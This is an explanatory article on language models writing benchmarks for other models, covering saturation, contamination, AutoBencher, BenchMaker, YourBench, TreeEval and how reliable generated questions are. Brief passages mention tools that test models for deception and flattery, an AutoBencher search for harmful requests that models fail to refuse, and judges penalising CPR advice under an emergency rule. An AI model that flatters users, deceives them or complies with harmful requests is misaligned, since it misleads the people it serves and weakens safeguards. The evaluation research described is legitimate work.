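# Using one language model to write the tests for others, and why a fixed shared test set reduces variability

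## What does it mean for one language model to write the test for another?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of several thousand grade-school arithmetic problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to compare models.

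People used to write nearly all of these questions themselves or take them from exams, competitions and the records of software projects. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to write them. One model writes the questions, other models answer them, and often a model marks the answers as well. How far anyone can trust the results depends partly on the quality of the questions and partly on whether all the models get the same ones.

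### Why hand-written tests wear out

The first problem is that models' scores approach the maximum. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74% to 95% within two years. Cao, Hong and colleagues cite this rise in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* as a sign that people cannot rewrite tests by hand fast enough. When the leading models all score in the mid-nineties, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, and researchers call it saturated.

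Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. For each of 60 widely used benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected statistical uncertainty in that gap. They used this ratio, $R$, to define a saturation index, $e^{-R^2}$, which is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more.

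That count depends on one assumption. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that 400 questions count as 20. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, their convention gives an index of about 0.93, while counting all 400 questions gives about 0.24. They found that switching between the two conventions hardly changes the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, though the general pattern is hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

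Some people who build benchmarks are relaxed about this. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, which makes its own tests, Greg Burnham points out that GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. He adds that people can learn something about how far AI has come even from a test that models ace on the day of its release. That seems right, but such a test does little to help someone who wants to know which of two leading models is better.

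Leakage is a separate problem. Models learn from text that developers gather from the web, and published benchmarks are on the web. When questions or answers end up in the training text (researchers call this contamination), a high score may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, probed three models from different companies on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some tasks, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, needed only a task's identifier. Keeping the questions private is the obvious defence against leaks, but it may do little about the ceiling: Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones. (Only four of their 60 were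 private, so this is weak evidence.)

Writing test questions by hand also takes a lot of labour. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects, nearly 1,000 experts competed for a $500,000 prize pool. According to Epoch AI, the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time failed to answer correctly, then put those through two further rounds of expert review. Questions written by experts can still contain errors. The June 2026 update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that professional mathematicians had written and vetted. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it has withdrawn its advice to use them. These figures provide a human baseline for judging mistakes in model-written questions.

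A model can write thousands of questions for the price of running it. This saves people the work of writing them and avoids leakage for as long as the questions stay new. It does not by itself make the test harder, because the model may well write easy questions.

### One question, three roles

Suppose a researcher wants to test knowledge of twentieth-century history. She gives one model, the *generator*, an encyclopedia article on the Suez crisis and asks it for a question about causes. The generator returns an *item*, the unit from which tests are built: "Why did Britain and France pull their troops out of the Suez Canal zone so soon after landing in 1956?" It also supplies a *reference answer* that the test will treat as correct, which is that the United States refused to support the pound until the troops left. Its marking scheme gives one point for naming the American financial pressure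 and half a point for a reply that mentions only international disapproval.

The researcher now sends the question, without the reference answer, to the models she wants to compare, called the *targets*. Target A replies that Washington blocked financial help to Britain. Target B replies that the United Nations condemned the invasion and that Moscow made threats.

A third model, the *judge*, receives the question, the reference answer, the marking scheme and each reply. It gives A one point and B half a point. After a few hundred such items, each target's average is its score on the test.

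Every step can go wrong. A historian might say that the reference answer is too narrow and that B deserved a higher score. The judge might have raised A's score because of its prose. If A is the same model as the generator, its reply could match the reference answer for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of history.

Many tests don't need a judge, because a short program can mark answers that are multiple-choice or numeric. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote items in several formats, and about 22% of the replies needed a judge. In other tests, a single model both writes the items and marks the replies. Below, *evaluator model* means a model that writes items, marks replies, or does both.

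Having the same model write the questions and judge the answers may make its judgments more accurate. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, first used GPT-4 only as a judge, on questions written by people, and found that 18 of its 100 judgments were wrong. They attributed the errors to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge of the subject matter, and reasoned that a judge that also writes the questions can keep to what it knows. When human experts checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions, all were correct. The drawbacks are that the test covers only what the evaluator model knows, and that the evaluator model has an obvious conflict of interest if it takes the test itself.

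### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Writers on this subject often contrast "static" benchmarks with "dynamic" ones, but they use "dynamic" to mean two quite different things. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static benchmark as a set $D$ of prompts and expected outputs with a scoring function. A dynamic benchmark adds a transformation $T$ that changes the set over time, so the test at time $t$ is $D_t = T_t(D)$.

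LiveBench fits this definition well. It is "dynamic" in the sense that its maintainers renew the test with questions from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. They add new questions every month according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), or every few months according to Chen and colleagues. LiveBench scores answers without a judge model.

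But Chen and colleagues put TreeEval under the same heading, and in TreeEval a model chooses each follow-up question based on the target's previous reply, so two targets tested at the same time can face different questions. The formula does not quite cover this case, because $D_t$ depends only on time, and a reactive test also needs an index for the target. The difference matters a great deal for comparing scores, because a test renewed between rounds can still give every target in a round the same questions, while a reactive test changes the questions as each target answers. Calling the first kind "renewed" and the second "live" avoids the confusion.

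### Three ways to hand out the questions

This leaves three arrangements.

With a *shared test set*, the generator writes the items once, and the researcher gives them to every target without changing them. Targets A and B get the Suez question today, and a new target C gets the same question next year.

A *regenerated set* is one the generator writes from the same instructions in a later round. Next year the generator might write a question about why the Soviet Union lifted the Berlin blockade in 1949. A, B and C would all still answer the same questions in that round, but comparing their scores with this year's would be less reliable, because the Berlin question may be easier than this year's question.

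*Live generation* means that the evaluator model writes items during the test, separately for each target or pair of targets, and often in response to their replies. A and B begin with the same question, but based on their replies the evaluator might write a follow-up for A about how dependent Britain was on American loans and one for B about the Soviet threats, so they take different tests from that point on.

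A shared test set makes scores comparable, because no target can score higher by getting easier questions. Regeneration provides fresh questions but makes scores somewhat less comparable between rounds. With live generation, the questions fit each target, so scores are somewhat less comparable between targets.

### From 2022 to 2026

The idea became prominent in December 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez, Ringer and colleagues. They wanted to test behaviour more than knowledge, for example whether a model repeats a user's political opinions back to them. They had language models write 154 data sets on such traits, and people who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. A small team could now repeat at will work that would have taken annotators months.

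In June 2023, Bai and colleagues used the method to test knowledge. GPT-4 wrote a shared test set of 10,000 questions, ten in each of 1,000 subject areas, and eight targets answered them. Bai and colleagues also tried live generation by sampling 1,000 answers that had earned full marks and having GPT-4 write a follow-up question to each, tailored to what the target had said. They proposed writing new questions periodically, which would make the test a regenerated set, but they didn't try this.

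The scores now matter only as history, but the problems they exposed remain. On the shared questions, LLaMA-65B, a model without conversational training, earned full marks for 62.9% of its answers after seeing five worked examples. Vicuna-13B reached 96.5% and ChatGPT 99.3%, so the top scores were already near the maximum when the test was first used. Comparing answers side by side still separated the top two, with GPT-4 preferring ChatGPT's 68% of the time. On the live follow-ups, LLaMA-65B fell to 53.2% while ChatGPT scored 100%. That gap is harder to interpret because each model answered questions based on its own earlier replies.

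Bai and colleagues also let four models take turns as the evaluator model, each writing 100 questions and marking the other three models' answers. ChatGPT earned full marks on 41% of its answers when Claude was the evaluator and on 100% when Bard was. Claude may have written harder questions or marked more strictly, but we can't tell which from these results because it did both jobs. A score from such a test therefore means little unless we know which model ran it.

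Later work tried to make the questions harder. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) gave the generator reference material, such as Wikipedia articles, that the targets could not see. In 2025 the focus returned to behaviour. That October the AI company Anthropic launched Petri, a toolbox in which one model simulates the people and situations a target might meet and a judge checks the transcripts for deception or flattery. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool released in December, takes a single behaviour and writes many scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

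By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how well models write tests. In March Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same brief (plus two more in one subject) and collected 16,669 items. They had to discard between 3.5% and 14.1% of the items, depending on which of the six had written them. Models that were better at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them, with a correlation of about 0.37.

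In *EvalBuilder* (October 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues asked AI agents to build whole benchmarks. An agent gets up to 16 hours and the results of an expensive existing benchmark, and has to produce a cheap substitute that ranks models in the same order. It writes the tasks and the scoring code, tries them on a group of models, and revises whatever fails to separate them. The researchers then ran the finished benchmark on those models again, and on models the agent could not query while building it.

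## How does a model write a test set, and how good are its questions?

When simply asked for exam questions, a language model tends to pick famous topics and write easy questions, some with wrong answers. Most published methods are meant to fix these problems, but they use quite different approaches.

### Searching for a hard topic

Li and colleagues treat test-writing as a search. In their system, AutoBencher, the user names a broad subject such as history, and the generator looks for a narrower topic within it that the targets handle badly. GPT-4 was the generator in most of their experiments. A run has six steps:

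1. The generator proposes five topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution.
2. AutoBencher discards unimportant ones. In history, economics and science, a topic survives only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
3. For each surviving topic, the generator retrieves relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions and reference answers from them.
4. A target of modest ability answers the questions without the articles, and GPT-4 marks the replies as judge.
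5. The generator receives a list of the topics so far, with the target's accuracy on each, and proposes five more that should be harder. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for eight rounds.
6. All 17 targets take the small tests that remain, usually about 20. AutoBencher picks the topic with the best overall score, and the generator writes 300 to 500 questions on it. These become the shared test set.

Much of the test's difficulty comes from step 5, which gives the generator the target's scores on earlier topics. If the target got 90% on events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, the generator can propose more topics like the history of science. When Li and colleagues removed this feedback and just asked for difficult topics, the best target's error rate on the resulting test fell from 44% to 26% in history and from 48% to 14% in science. The search costs about $15 in model fees,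 and running and marking all 17 targets adds roughly $45.

Using certain models' failures to steer the search will probably make the finished test harder on those models, even though every model gets the same questions. Li and colleagues also used AutoBencher to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse, with five models supplying the feedback. All five refused AutoBencher's requests less often than those in HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, refused 90% of HarmBench's requests and 60% of AutoBencher's. Of the five models that had supplied no feedback, four refused AutoBencher's requests more often than HarmBench's. The exception was GPT-4o, whose smaller version, GPT-4o mini, had supplied feedback.

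### Difficulty, separability and novelty

The overall score in step 6 has three parts. The accuracy of target $m$ on a small test is $v_m$, the number of targets is $M$, and their average accuracy is $\bar{v}$.

*Difficulty* is the error rate of the best target:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max_m v_m$$

*Separability* is the average distance between a target's accuracy and the mean:

$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |v_m - \bar{v}|$$

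If three targets score 70%, 55% and 40%, difficulty is 0.30 and separability is 0.10.

*Novelty* measures how far a test departs from what older benchmarks would predict. AutoBencher fits a linear regression that predicts each target's accuracy on the new test from its accuracies on the old ones. It then compares the predicted accuracies $\hat{v}$ with the real ones:

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\hat{v}, v)$$

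Novelty is 0 if the old benchmarks predict the order of the targets perfectly, and about 1 if they don't help predict it. AutoBencher sums novelty, difficulty and separability, multiplying separability by ten to bring the terms to a similar size.

### How a weaker model can test a stronger one

A generator that writes questions from memory mostly can't test a model that knows more than it does. Li and colleagues had a generator write economics questions without the Wikipedia articles. The best target models got everything right and the median one got 95%, so the test hardly separated them.

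The solution is to give the generator information that the targets lack, which Li and colleagues call privileged information. Given an encyclopedia article, the generator only has to read a passage and turn a fact into a question, while the target has to answer from memory. Reading is much easier than remembering, so a model that reads only moderately well can write questions that a better-informed model gets wrong. The article also gives some assurance that the reference answer is right.

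In mathematics, the generator writes each question together with a short Python program that computes the answer, and AutoBencher runs the program and stores the output. The target models must answer without Python. For tests in other languages, the generator writes the question in English, where models tend to reason best, and a translation system converts it. This method fails for languages that the system translates poorly. Li and colleagues suggest other advantages for the generator, such as more computing time or tasks that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, the generator can quickly multiply two large primes and then write a question that requires factoring the product.

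Privileged information makes questions harder by letting the question writer ask about obscure facts in an article the target model can't see. One of AutoBencher's science questions asks how far the carbon isotope ratio of buried organic matter lies below normal. Few people would call a model weak for missing that. A target with a search tool could also look up the same article, which would remove the question writer's advantage.

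### What AutoBencher found in 2024

Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's tests with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. In history, the best target got about 90% on MMLU's questions and 56% on AutoBencher's. The best score fell from 94% to 68% in economics and from 60% to about 53% in science. Novelty rose from 0.05 on MMLU to 0.39 on AutoBencher's tests in history, from 0.13 to 0.43 in economics and from 0.22 to 0.39 in science. Some of the extra difficulty comes from the format, because a guesser gets a quarter of MMLU's four-option questions right and AutoBencher's sample questions offer no options.

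The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so the scores are out of date. In the most striking result, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but near the bottom on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It did similarly badly on the Permian extinction. OpenChat-3.5, a far smaller model, came near the top on Fordism.

### Two other recipes

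BenchMaker, from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), gives the generator only a short description of the ability to test, with no documents. To avoid repeating questions, the generator first lists attributes that a question could have, with possible values for each. For a history test, the attributes might be the period, the region and whether the question asks about a cause or a consequence. Each question then gets a random combination of values. The generator writes five candidates for it and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of earlier questions.

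The model also checks each item as it writes it, and starts the item again if it finds a mistake. Then it answers each question several times without seeing the reference answer. If its most common answer disagrees with the reference, it compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. The share of attempts that disagree serves as a difficulty label, and the hardest questions become examples for the generator, which tries to write harder ones.

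GPT-4o mini generates a question in 0.38 minutes for half a US cent, so 500 questions cost $2.50. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on both a generated test and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the two sets of accuracies correlated at 0.967. Simply asking GPT-4o mini for questions, without the method's extra steps, already gave a correlation of 0.850. The extra steps helped more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they raised the correlation from 0.687 to 0.935.

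*YourBench* (2025) presents an open-source tool for turning your own documents into a test. The software converts the documents to plain text and splits them into passages. Several language models then write questions. Each model receives a summary of the whole document and one passage at a time, or several from different places when a question should combine them. It must support every answer with word-for-word quotations. A program compares the quotations with the passage and drops items whose average match is 85% or lower. Different models often write nearly the same question, so the software groups near-duplicates, keeps one question from each group and gives it more weight if the group was large.

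To validate its tool, *YourBench* recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each. Each subject cost under $2 and took under five minutes. The average scores ranked eight target models in the same order as the real MMLU did.

### Wrong answers and broken questions

A wrong reference answer does more harm than a dull question, because every target that answers correctly is marked wrong. Several groups have had people check samples of model-written questions and answers. For example, in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading benchmarks under the original writers' rules. CondaQA tests understanding of what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests counting, comparison or arithmetic over a passage.

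| Generated test | Who checked | What counted as a fault | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher (Li and colleagues) | Crowd workers; doctoral students for maths | Wrong reference answer | 5% |
| BenchMaker (Yuan and colleagues) | The researchers, on 80 items | Wrong answer or no correct option | 7.5% |
| *YourBench* | 20 annotators, on 2,000 items | Unclear, senseless or unanswerable from the document | About 15% |
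| DROP, recreated (Gill and colleagues) | One researcher, on about 100 items | Broke the writing rules | 11% |
| CondaQA, recreated (Gill and colleagues) | One researcher, on 114 items | Broke the writing rules | 27% |

These percentages measure different things. The 85% of *YourBench* questions that passed were clear and answerable, but their stored answers could still be wrong. Small samples can also mislead. With their final prompt for DROP, Gill and colleagues found all 16 questions valid in a trial batch, but only 88.7% valid in the larger one. BenchMaker's 7.5% is six items out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 15%. Still, most of these rates look tolerable compared with the 42% for the hand-written FrontierMath.

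An item can also have a correct answer but test the wrong thing. AutoBencher wrote a set on the "probability of two dependent events". One sample question asks for the chance of rolling a one and then flipping tails, which are independent events. Another has an answer of 1, because it asks for the chance of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Checking questions by hand is slow, so some developers have models do it. For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 2,703 questions about microscope images and had four models rate a sample of 200 for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The average ratings ran from 3.86 to 4.71 out of 5. Xiao and colleagues report no human check, and three of the four raters also took the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.594 on the test's main measure, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 0.814. Xiao and colleagues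 suspect that GPT-5.5 has become more cautious, but faulty reference answers might explain part of the drop. The average ratings can't rule this out because they don't show how many answers are wrong.

Model checkers can miss faulty test items. Yuan and colleagues examined their 80 items by hand and found six that were faulty. A model judge had flagged five items, but only three of them were among those six, so it missed half of the faulty ones.

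How much do a few faulty items matter? Yuan and colleagues argue that they leave the ranking alone. Suppose a share $K$ of the items is faulty, targets A and B have true accuracies $a$ and $b$ on the sound items, and both have the same accuracy $p$ on the faulty ones. Their observed accuracies are then

$$\bar{a} = (1-K)a + Kp, \qquad \bar{b} = (1-K)b + Kp$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

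$$\bar{a} - \bar{b} = (1-K)(a-b)$$

The order is unchanged and the gap shrinks slightly. With 7.5% faulty items, a true gap of 4 points shows up as 3.7.

The weak assumption is that both targets have the same $p$. If A matches the faulty answers 60% of the time and B only 20%, A gains three unearned points. A model that shares the generator's misconceptions would match the faulty answers more often, and the generator itself is the obvious model to suspect.

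Tests of behaviour have no reference answers, but they can go wrong in a similar way. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adapted AutoBencher's search to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 rules, 16 models answered all 2,360, and judges decided whether each reply complied. One OpenAI rule about imminent danger calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, and a low score on it does not show that a model handles emergencies badly. They also chose the prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so a model's percentage does not show how often it breaks the rules in ordinary use.

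### Easy, narrow and repetitive questions

Asking the generator for harder questions works surprisingly badly. Yuan and colleagues requested difficulty levels from 1 to 10 and compared those levels with how often the target models failed. For questions in the style of MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation was 0.021, practically zero. Having the generator rate the finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.089. It reached 0.415 when the generator answered the questions itself and its failures served as the rating. Apparently a model has to attempt a question before it can judge the question's difficulty well.

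Difficulty is also hard to separate from error. In BenchMaker's maths test, the tested models initially failed 63% of the hardest fifth of the questions. This fell to 52% after Yuan and colleagues added the two steps that correct mistakes, and they suspect that wrong reference answers had made the questions look hard. When they then tried to make the questions harder, the failure rate rose to 77%. But a model judge's rating of the questions' correctness fell from 1.02 to 0.93, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1, so some of the added difficulty probably came from errors too.

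Models that write more varied questions also tend to write fewer valid ones. *YourBench* measured diversity by how far apart a generator's questions lie in a numerical representation of their meaning, and how evenly they spread over clusters of topics. OpenAI's o3 mini wrote the most valid questions of any generator (96%) but scored lowest on diversity, at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. It seems to have stuck to routine questions about easily identifiable facts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored highest on diversity, at 0.93, with 81% of its questions valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, with a diversity score of 0.90 and 90% of its questions valid.

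Questions can also look more varied than they are. The random attributes in BenchMaker clearly widened the vocabulary of its maths questions, but the pattern of which targets got which questions right was no more varied than before. This suggests that the new questions tested much the same skills in different words.

AutoBencher is designed to produce a test on one topic, so a target model's score on Fordism, for example, doesn't measure its knowledge of economics as a whole. Crowd workers rated AutoBencher's economics questions as slightly more important on average than MMLU's, but they rated 10% of AutoBencher's questions as having no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's.

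*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) aims to widen the coverage of tests for agents that search a company's documents for evidence. Its generator groups related concepts in the documents and spreads its questions across those groups, and across kinds of user and kinds of question. It also writes some questions that the documents cannot answer, by making one controlled change to an answerable one. On five document collections, existing test sets had no questions for 31% to 59% of the topic clusters, compared with 0% to 18% for CoverSynth's sets.

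### Separating models is not the same as measuring them well

The most favourable result for generated tests also comes from Sharma and colleagues. They compared three Claude models of increasing size in two agent frameworks and on two document collections, making 12 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the larger model's lead lay above zero in all 12 comparisons on the generated sets, but in only four on the human-written sets, even though the generated sets had fewer questions (128 and 147, against 374 and 685).

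This is in large part because the human questions were too easy. On RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents, every search system found all the necessary documents for 91% of the human questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. A developer choosing between agents would find the generated test more useful.

Sharma and colleagues assumed in advance that the larger model should win and counted a comparison as a success when it did. The separation between models could therefore come from anything that improves with size, including persistence in searching or skill at guessing what an unclear question means. Their checks on the evidence gave mixed results. When a strong model received only the passages that supposedly contain the answer, it answered 72% of the generated questions correctly on one collection and 91% on the other, against 61% and 90% of the human-written ones. But on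 RepLiQA, irrelevant passages were enough to answer the generated questions more often than the human-written ones.

Chance can also separate models' scores. If 17 target models answered 50 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, their separability under AutoBencher's formula would be about 0.055. Because separability has a weight of ten, this would add more than half a point to the overall score. A larger test shrinks this effect, which is a good reason to write 300 or more questions for the final set.

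*YourBench* reports that its generated questions reproduce an established ranking of models perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of good questions than it seems. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between the generated and original scores was only 0.38. The order of the models' average scores also depends on some tiny gaps. Based on the subject scores, Qwen1 72B beat Qwen2.5 7B by about a quarter of a point on the generated questions, but each average is uncertain by about a point.

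The results for individual subjects are even stranger. In social science, Qwen2.5 7B scored 51% on the generated questions, and Qwen2.5 72B, which is ten times larger, scored 52%. On the original questions they scored 88% and 91%. The generated questions may be hard in a way that model size doesn't help with, or many of them may have faulty answers. We can't determine which from the perfect ranking of the averages.

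Agreement is also easy to reach when the target models differ widely. The eight models ranged from a small 2023 model to a large 2024 one, and almost any test of language ability would put those two in the same order. Yuan and colleagues got 0.850 from plain prompting, which supports the same conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues and *YourBench* count agreement with older benchmarks as success, while Li and colleagues reward disagreement and call it novelty. Either goal can make sense, depending on whether someone wants a fresh copy of an old test or wants to find out something the old test missed. But neither measure can establish that the questions are good, because a faithful copy keeps the original's flaws and a set of wrong reference answers could easily look novel.

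### The same test written by people

A more informative check is to compare human and model versions of the same test. Gill and colleagues did this with CondaQA and DROP. They showed researchers a human question and a generated one side by side, and the researchers judged the generated questions valid slightly more often (65% against 58% for CondaQA, and 81% against 78% for DROP).

The generated DROP questions were also easier than the human ones, and all five targets scored between 17 and 24 points higher on them. The targets ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, but not of CondaQA. CondaQA asks one question about four slightly different versions of a passage, and a target succeeds only if it gets all four right. Llama 3.3 came first on the human version, with 51%, and last on the generated one, with 36%. The three OpenAI models took the top three places on the generated version,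 which an OpenAI model had written.

Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human ones, even just for ranking models, but their evidence does not fully support this. The published percentages fit only 43 human and 44 generated bundles, so Llama's fall is from 22 successes to 16, which could be chance. The comparison of difficulty is also uneven, because DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older model could not answer, and GPT-4 Turbo did not have to. Gill and colleagues also removed generated questions on which human answerers disagreed, and some of those were probably hard. The study does show that people can approve a generated question without realizing that it is too easy.

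Li and colleagues gave crowd workers the topics that AutoBencher had found and access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write about 50 challenging questions on each topic. The best target model failed 13% of the human-written questions in economics and 32% of the generated ones. The rates were 27% and 44% in history, and 27% and 48% in science. So a good deal of the difficulty came from how GPT-4 wrote the questions, not from the topics.

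The human study also tests the claim that Gemini Pro had gaps in its knowledge. On Fordism, the model ranked fifteenth of 17 whether GPT-4 or people wrote the questions. On the Permian extinction, it ranked fourteenth on the generated questions but fifth on the human-written ones, and on the history topic it rose from sixteenth to eighth. Li and colleagues say the human study confirms that AutoBencher's topics expose real weaknesses, but for Gemini Pro only the Fordism gap appeared on both sets of questions. The ranks are rough because each topic had only 50 questions.

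## How do question trees work, and can many models share one tree?

A fixed list of questions usually contains many that are too easy or too hard to tell two particular models apart. A question tree is meant to avoid such questions. Follow-up questions branch from earlier ones, and the results so far determine which branches the test follows.

### How TreeEval grows a tree

Li, Lan and Yang (2024), in *TreeEval*, used such a tree to compare two targets at a time. Their system works as follows:

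1. TreeEval picks a topic from a fixed list, such as technology and communication, and the generator (GPT-4) writes a question about it.
2. Both targets answer the question.
3. A judge picks the better answer or declares a tie, then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because the order can influence a model's verdict. If the same answer wins both times, its author gets 2 points and the other target gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1.
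4. If the targets tie, a model extracts subtopics from both answers. TreeEval keeps three that are close to the original topic but different from each other.
5. The generator writes several candidate questions on each subtopic. TreeEval keeps the one that best fits the subtopic and least resembles earlier questions.

For example, one tree asks how 5G networks help smart cities and later asks how they help smart home devices.

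TreeEval grows the tree breadth-first, asking all the questions at one level before going deeper. It stops following a branch when a question produces a winner, when a group of sibling questions together shows a clear winner, or when the branch reaches a depth of three. The test should therefore be longer when the two targets are evenly matched. But the judge also produces a tie if its verdict changes when the answers swap places, so a long test can mean that the judge is unreliable.

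The final score is a weighted average over all the questions. The weight of question $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{1}{d} \times w_{\text{topic}} \times \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^{0.4}$$

Here $d$ is the question's distance from the root of the tree, and $\sigma$ measures how much the results of its sibling questions vary. The factor $w_{\text{topic}}$ is 1 if the topic came from the losing target's answer and 0.5 otherwise. TreeEval scales the result so that the two targets' scores add up to 5, so a score of 2.5 means they are equal.

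Li, Lan and Yang write that deeper questions matter more, but their formula gives a question at distance $d$ a weight of $1/d$, so one at distance 3 counts a third as much as one at distance 1. The formula makes more sense than the wording, because targets reach a deep question only after tying on the ones above it. The target that wins there probably has only a small advantage, which should move the score less. The topic weight is also unclear, because it refers to a loser, but follow-ups come only after ties, which have no loser. The loser may be whichever target is behind in the session so far.

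### How well did TreeEval rank models?

In their main experiment, Li, Lan and Yang tested six open models from 2023. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the reference and compared each of the other five with it three times, using an average of 45.1 questions per comparison. They then checked the ranking against AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard on which a model judges answers to about 800 fixed questions.

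The rank correlation between TreeEval and AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.83. The top three places matched, but Zephyr-7B came fourth on TreeEval and last on AlpacaEval 2.0. A random ordering of six models would agree this well only about 3% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. MMLU, with over 14,000 questions, reached only 0.43. We would expect it to agree less with AlpacaEval 2.0, because it counts correct answers while the other two tests have a model choose between two answers. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that TreeEval is the better test. For two other groups of models, the correlations between TreeEval and AlpacaEval 2.0 were 0.94 and 0.70.

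The test length only partly followed the gap in scores between the targets. Xwin-13B scored 2.67, the closest to the reference, and needed 62 questions, while Yi-34B scored 3.48 and needed 32. But WizardLM-13B, which scored 1.10 and was further from the reference than either, needed 45.

The choice of reference is a bigger problem. Li, Lan and Yang suggest that even a randomly chosen reference gives a ranking close to the one from comparing every pair. They also published scores for every pair, so readers can work out the ranking under each reference. Mistral's 0.83 is the highest of the six correlations with AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr gives 0.77, and Yi and Xwin give 0.60. Vicuna-33B and WizardLM give about −0.03, which is practically no correlation.

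Yi scored 3.25 to Zephyr's 1.75 when the two were compared directly, but against Vicuna, Zephyr scored 3.70 and Yi only 2.90. Zephyr may be better at the things Vicuna is bad at, but the two were also tested against Vicuna on different questions, so Zephyr may have had a more favourable test. Chance could also play a part. Scores against Mistral hardly changed between repeats, but those for Xwin against Vicuna had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

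Li, Lan and Yang also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average questions | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the wrong order, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TreeEval | 45.1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Depth-first growth | 149.4 | 0.37 | 5 |
| No topics from the answers | 49.3 | 0.31 | 6 |
| No weight for depth | 45.1 | 0.77 | 3 |
| No weight for topic origin | 45.1 | 0.77 | 3 |
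| No weight for sibling agreement | 45.1 | 0.71 | 4 |

Depth-first growth follows one branch to the bottom before it tries the next, so TreeEval can't use the results of sibling questions to stop early. This makes the test more than three times as long and the ranking worse. The evidence for the weights is much weaker, since removing any one of them puts only one or two more pairs in the wrong order.

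Every comparison in these experiments had its own trees. A third model would get new questions, partly based on its own answers, and even the same pair would get new ones in a second run. Li, Lan and Yang call the sessions "irreproducible" and regard this as a protection against leaks. But it also prevents anyone from giving a new model the same test the old ones took.

### PrismBench and the search for failures

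*PrismBench* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2026) instead uses a tree to find the programming tasks that a single target fails. Each node is a kind of task defined by one or more of ten concepts (such as recursion or sorting) and one of five difficulty levels. A child node adds a concept or raises the difficulty. For example, "recursion, easy" can lead to "recursion, medium" or to "recursion and sorting, easy".

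When the search visits a node, GPT-4o mini writes a new task of that kind. The target writes a solution and a set of tests for the task, without seeing either one while it writes the other. PrismBench then runs the solution against the tests, and no judge affects the score. If the solution fails, the target sees the errors and can try to repair its code.

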